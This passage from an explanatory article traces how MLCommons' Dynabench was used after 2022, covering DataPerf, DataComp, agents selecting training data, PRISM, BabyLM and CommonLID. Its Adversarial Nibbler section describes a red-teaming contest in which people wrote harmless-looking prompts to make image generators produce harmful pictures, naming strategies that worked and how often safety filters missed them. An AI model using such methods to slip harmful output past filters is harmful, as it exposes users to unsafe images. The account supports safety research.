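The bigger weakness was that entrants could run the scoring themselves, so Mazumder and colleagues had no real way to enforce their rule against inspecting the evaluation data when choosing training examples. They planned a "closed division" to deal with this, in which entrants would submit an algorithm and the organisers would run it on training data the entrants had never seen. This would also have tested whether a method worked in general, while the open contests could reward a list of examples picked by hand. The debugging guide mentioned both divisions, but MLCommons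 announced only one set of winners and did not say which division they had entered.

A second round could have fixed some of these problems. When MLCommons announced the winners, it said it would "shortly announce the DataPerf 2024 challenges". It does not seem to have done so, or to have published results from any later round of the four scored challenges. In April 2026 the project's code repository still described only the 2023 challenges.

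### DataComp and what followed

At almost the same time, in April 2023, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues introduced *DataComp*, a contest with far more data, to build training sets for CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions. They argued that earlier data-centric contests, including DataPerf, had used too little data to reflect how developers now train such models. Their pool had 12.8 billion picture-caption pairs from the web.

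DataComp has two tracks. Entrants filter the pool in one and can bring data from elsewhere in the other. They then run a fixed training program themselves and test the model on 38 sets of tasks. The contest has four sizes, and one training run takes about four GPU-hours at the smallest and about 40,000 at the largest. Entrants therefore supply their own computing power, whereas DataPerf kept its models small enough for a central platform to score.

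Gadre and colleagues' best dataset kept only 1.4 billion of the pairs. A model trained on it reached 79.2% on ImageNet without any training specific to that test. OpenAI's original CLIP, with the same design and the same amount of computing, had scored 75.5%. Gadre and colleagues also found that the ranking of filtering methods was largely the same at all four sizes, so a university group can test a filter at a small size with some confidence that it will work at full scale. DataPerf had no comparable evidence for its small classifiers.

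DataComp-LM, a version for language models, followed in 2024. *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* (2025) uses it to test a new selection method because the benchmark standardises training settings and evaluation. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) still uses DataComp-LM's quality filter as a standard point of comparison. The filter is a small classifier that keeps web pages resembling good answers to questions, with examples taken partly from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

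By 2026, researchers had started to shift from studying which data people should choose to studying whether AI systems could choose it. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026) groups DataPerf with DataComp as tests of traditional methods, such as filtering and removing duplicates. It instead tests how well language models can produce training data and judge its quality.

Feiyang Kang, the joint winner of the acquisition challenge, has since tested coding agents on data selection. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents a fixed training recipe and a fixed model that answers questions about pictures, and asked them to pick 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000. Each agent had ten attempts and saw its scores after each one. The best agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7, averaged 33.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for random selection,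 33.3 and 33.2 for two published methods, and 37.1 for training on the whole pool.

The agents mostly adjusted the proportions of different sources and seldom tried a new kind of method. They did better when Kang and colleagues required them to cite and adapt a published method at every step. One agent then combined two existing ideas, favouring examples that were difficult for the model and filtering out noisy ones, and beat the published methods using a tenth as much data. Newer models may need less such prompting.

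The agents in these experiments worked roughly as the Columbia team had on Dynabench, submitting, checking the score and trying again. Kang and colleagues check each submission for text copied from the tests, but they count each session's best score on the same benchmarks that guided the search, so some of the gain may come from fitting those benchmarks. They partly allow for luck by comparing the agents with the best of ten random selections, which scored 32.5. The best agent's average was still 1.2 points higher.

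## After the move, was Dynabench still used to test models with people?

Yes, people tested models on Dynabench in at least three large projects after the 2022 transfer. But only one, Adversarial Nibbler, asked people to make the models fail, and none repeated Dynabench's full cycle of attack and retraining. Other groups used the platform for leaderboards and for labelling text, with no live model.

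### Adversarial Nibbler

MLCommons announced Adversarial Nibbler in March 2023 alongside the four scored DataPerf challenges, but its first round ran from 1 July to 10 October. By then the makers of image generators had dealt with many of the obvious problems, such as requests that openly describe violence. The organisers were looking for the remaining failures, in which a harmless-looking prompt produces a harmful picture. Such failures can also affect users who have no bad intent.

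In *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024), a participant typed a prompt, and the website returned up to 12 pictures from five image generators: DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. It shuffled the pictures and hid which model had made each one. If none was harmful, the participant could change the prompt and try again. Otherwise they picked a harmful picture and answered four questions: what strategy they had used, how they would reword the prompt to describe the picture plainly, what kind of harm it showed, and which group of people it targeted, if any. The site saved every attempt, including those that participants never submitted.

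On most Dynabench tasks, participants check one another's examples. Quaye and colleagues thought it would be unethical to require this when the material could be disturbing, so they hired 14 professional raters with safety training, and five of them judged each submission. The raters' screen blurred each picture until they chose to look at it, and they had access to specialised support. One item in ten was a control with a known answer, and on these the raters judged pictures correctly 92% of the time and prompts 82% of the time. Quaye and colleagues acknowledge that the raters were probably much less diverse than the participants.

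The participants had less support than the raters. The organisers gave participants links to guides on handling traumatic images, advised them to take breaks and limit the kinds of harm they looked for, and gave them the team's email address.

Each participant had two scores. The first, attack success, went up by 0.2 points for each rater who judged the prompt safe and the picture unsafe, up to 1 point per submission with five raters. Dynabench's original tasks had counted an example as either validated or not, but partial credit suited a subject on which reasonable people disagree. The second score, creativity, multiplied the first. It rewarded variety in strategies, harms, targeted groups and wording, but its largest part, 0.5 out of a possible 0.85, went to people who submitted few near-duplicates.

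### What the entries showed

In the first round, 214 people tried at least one prompt and 88 submitted something. They tried about 12,000 different prompts and submitted 1,518 prompt-picture pairs. One participant supplied about 37% of the pairs, so Quaye and colleagues analyzed only a sample of that person's entries.

The table compares the harms that participants reported with those that at least three of the five raters saw. A picture can count under more than one heading.

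| Type of harm | Pictures, according to participants | Pictures, according to at least three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 769 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 3 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 214 |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 36 | 4 |

The two groups roughly agreed about sexual content but almost never agreed about stereotypes. Quaye and colleagues suggest that what people see as a stereotype depends heavily on their background and experience. If so, a participant who found a real but culturally specific problem would have earned little or nothing for it.

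Participants most often said they had used no particular strategy and that it was unclear why the model had failed. Quaye and colleagues found two kinds of attack in the free-text answers that their categories had missed. Some played on wording, and others exploited gaps in what the models had learned about particular religions and cultures.

The organisers also ran the prompts through automatic safety filters, which passed 1,161. Raters judged 504 of those unsafe. Quaye and colleagues conclude that people notice clues from context that filters miss, which is probably part of the explanation. But the raters saw the picture before they judged the prompt, and a harmful picture can make innocent wording look suspicious.

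By majority vote, only about 470 submissions, or 31%, had both a safe prompt and an unsafe picture, as the challenge asked. That share is close to the lowest error rates from Dynabench's original tasks, but those rates covered every example people wrote, while Nibbler's participants submitted only what they believed had worked. They had about one confirmed success for every 26 prompts they tried. The image filters did better than the text filters but still missed about one in seven pictures that raters considered unsafe.

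More than 70% of the first round's participants were in North America and Europe, and none were in Africa. The organisers therefore aimed the second round, from October 2023 to January 2024, at sub-Saharan Africa, with events in Ghana and Nigeria. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) reports that 83 of the round's 111 participants came from the region and that the round added about 3,000 examples. Only about 3% of the prompts used African languages, so the round tested the models' knowledge of African cultures more than of African languages. Some participants considered a picture of a cat's eye potentially unsafe because people in their area associate cats with witchcraft, while raters elsewhere would probably have judged it safe.

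*From Seed to Harvest* (2025) reports that the dataset had 6,105 prompts after four rounds, 3,748 of them distinct, and uses them as a starting point for generating more with AI. The first two rounds supplied about three-quarters of the total.

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) followed up on the disagreements by showing 1,000 of the pairs, favouring those that had split the professional raters, to 637 people from 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity. Each pair got 20 to 30 ratings. A randomly chosen woman had about a 55% chance of giving a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man, and a Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher score than a White rater. Between the youngest and oldest groups, the figure was 50.3%, which is close to even. These gaps are real but small, and they come from pictures chosen because people disagreed about them.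 But they support the suspicion that Nibbler's scores depended partly on which raters the organisers had hired.

Of the projects Dynabench hosted in these years, Nibbler was the closest to the platform's original method, dynamic adversarial data collection. It had people, live models, independent checks and repeated rounds. But the organisers didn't train a better image generator on the entries for participants to test in the next round. Instead, they published the data for developers to use. They also chose not to say which models failed most often, partly to avoid helping attackers and partly because companies could change the models at any time without announcing it. The data are therefore useful for finding new kinds of failure, but don't show whether image generators became safer from one round to the next.

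### Asking people which model they prefer

In late 2023 a team led from Oxford used Dynabench to study what people want from chatbots. The team recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, including samples meant to match the populations of Britain and the United States. The participants had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*).

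Each person first filled in a survey about their background, values and views on how AI should behave. They were then asked to hold six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, so people wouldn't anchor on earlier scores. The favourite model then continued the conversation, giving two answers at a time to rate. At the end, the participant explained what had been good or bad.

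Companies use ratings like these to train chatbots, usually without publishing much about who gave them. Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of models changed with the people giving the ratings and the topic. Mistral 7B, a small model, rose seven places when they counted only participants from Africa. The most popular model among Americans had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared in the opening round.

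They also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. All-male groups tended to choose models that suited other people less well. An all-white group of 100 Americans chose models that did at least as well for the population on average as those chosen by a representative group, but these models were worse for non-white people.

The ranking is out of date. Kirk and colleagues had also told the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, which is shorter than usual for chatbots, and the participants were still mostly paid online workers who spoke English. The finding about who gives the ratings is more likely to last because it doesn't depend on any one model.

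The conversations took place on the Dynabench website, where Kirk built a custom interface with Ciro and Mosquera, two of the engineers affiliated with MLCommons. Meta AI helped fund the study, one of the platform's largest, through a "Dynabench Grant", which it may have awarded before giving up the platform.

In PRISM, people still interacted with live models but no longer competed against them. Participants often asked questions with no agreed answer, and Kirk and colleagues wanted to preserve the participants' disagreements.

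### A medical trial

The Oxford researchers also used Dynabench in a trial of chatbots as a source of medical advice. Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*; the full results are in *Nature Medicine*. They recruited 1,298 people to represent the adult population of the UK and gave them scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Some used a language model and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

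The people who used chatbots did no better than the control group. According to a press notice from Nature Asia, they identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. Yet the same kind of model did very well on standard tests of medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that people often left out important facts, and that the models sometimes gave misleading or wrong information. Slightly different questions could also get very different answers.

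This study is stronger evidence of how useful models are than Nibbler or PRISM, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random and registered their plan in advance. But the patients were invented. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a scenario can include, and may take more care over the answer. The models are also at least ten months old, and newer ones may be better at getting the necessary facts from users.

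MLCommons' data-centric group helped the researchers use Dynabench, which presumably hosted the conversations, as it had for PRISM. Three co-authors had worked on the platform's software or on other studies that used it. The result, from a setting that matters to the public, supports the original argument for Dynabench that high scores on fixed tests can mislead.

### Leaderboards and labels without a live model

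BabyLM used a much smaller part of Dynabench. It is a yearly contest to train language models on roughly the amount of text a child might encounter, far less than companies use. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that in 2023 every entry went through Dynabench, which had a leaderboard for each of the contest's three tracks. The organisers chose it because it could keep accepting entries after the contest ended. Visitors could also change how much each task counted, as on Facebook's Dynaboard.

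Nobody talked to the models on the site, so BabyLM was closer to the 2021 machine-translation contest than to Nibbler. The organisers planned to use Dynabench again in 2024, according to *[Call for Papers] The 2nd BabyLM Challenge* (2024). For 2025, *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025) directs entrants to a leaderboard on Hugging Face instead, without explaining the change. A leaderboard is easy to move, and Hugging Face already hosted many of the models that researchers wanted to compare.

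The most recent large project used Dynabench to label text. Developers who build training sets from the web need software that identifies the language of a page, but this software often fails on less common languages. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) adapted Dynabench so that volunteers could choose a language they knew, read web pages that might be in it, and highlight the lines in that language. Most of the pages came from the web archive Common Crawl, one of the data-centric group's partners.

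More than eighty people took part, and anyone who labelled at least 100 documents could become a co-author. The site had a leaderboard, but it ranked the volunteers by how many documents they had labelled. After cleaning, the data they had produced by 25 November 2025 came to 373,230 lines in 109 languages and dialects.

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues then tested eight language-identification programs on the lines. GlotLID, one of the best, had an F1 score of 96.5 on a set of clean, professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on the new web data, counting only languages it supports. The two tests cover different languages, so the gap doesn't measure only how much harder web text is. None of the eight programs scored above 75 on every dataset tested.

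The data are biased because existing programs, including GlotLID, chose which pages to show the volunteers, so pages that none of the programs recognised never reached a person. The original Dynabench was designed to exploit this kind of bias. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues accept it in order to cover rare languages, since a volunteer could otherwise read random web pages for a very long time without finding any in their own language. Volunteers also seem to have overused the interface's "select all" button, and the team had to remove English lines that volunteers had labelled as something else.

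### AILuminate

A different MLCommons working group built AILuminate, the organization's main safety benchmark. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) traces it to a trial version, 0.5, released by MLCommons in 2024. The trial version's developers listed ways it could give people a false sense of safety, and more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixing these problems for version 1.0. Mattson, Liang, Vanschoren and co-authors from NVIDIA, Meta, Google DeepMind, Qualcomm and many universities introduced version 1.0 in *AILuminate* (2025).

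The group behind it, AI Risk and Reliability, wants its benchmarks to help buyers choose products and governments make policy. MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* page lists four tasks for the group: collecting safety tests, defining benchmarks from them, setting rules for the process, and developing a "community platform for safety testing of AI systems". The platform is supposed to register tests, run them on AI systems and display the scores. Dynabench could already do much of this, but the page doesn't mention Dynabench.

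The group was already familiar with Dynabench. Peter Mattson, who chairs the group with Joaquin Vanschoren of Eindhoven University of Technology, had co-written the 2022 paper on Dynatask. Vidgen, whose hate speech task was one of Dynabench's original four, was the first author of the paper on version 0.5. Lora Aroyo, one of Nibbler's organisers, now helps lead the group's work on models that handle pictures as well as text. In 2024 she and Smith-Loud described Nibbler as "aligned with" the goals of MLCommons' AI Safety group, apparently the same group under an earlier name.

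It is unclear whether AILuminate used Dynabench or any of the examples people had written there. The shared staff make this possible but do not show that it happened. Nibbler's data would have been a poor fit for the first version of AILuminate, which tested language models, because Nibbler's prompts were for image generators. The older hate speech examples were closer in subject, but people had written them to fool classifiers, not to get a chatbot to say something harmful.

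MLCommons' largest safety project went to a group that planned its own platform. One plausible reason for the separate platform is that a company comparing two products needs the same test for both, and Dynabench's original tests changed from round to round. MLCommons has not given this as its reason.
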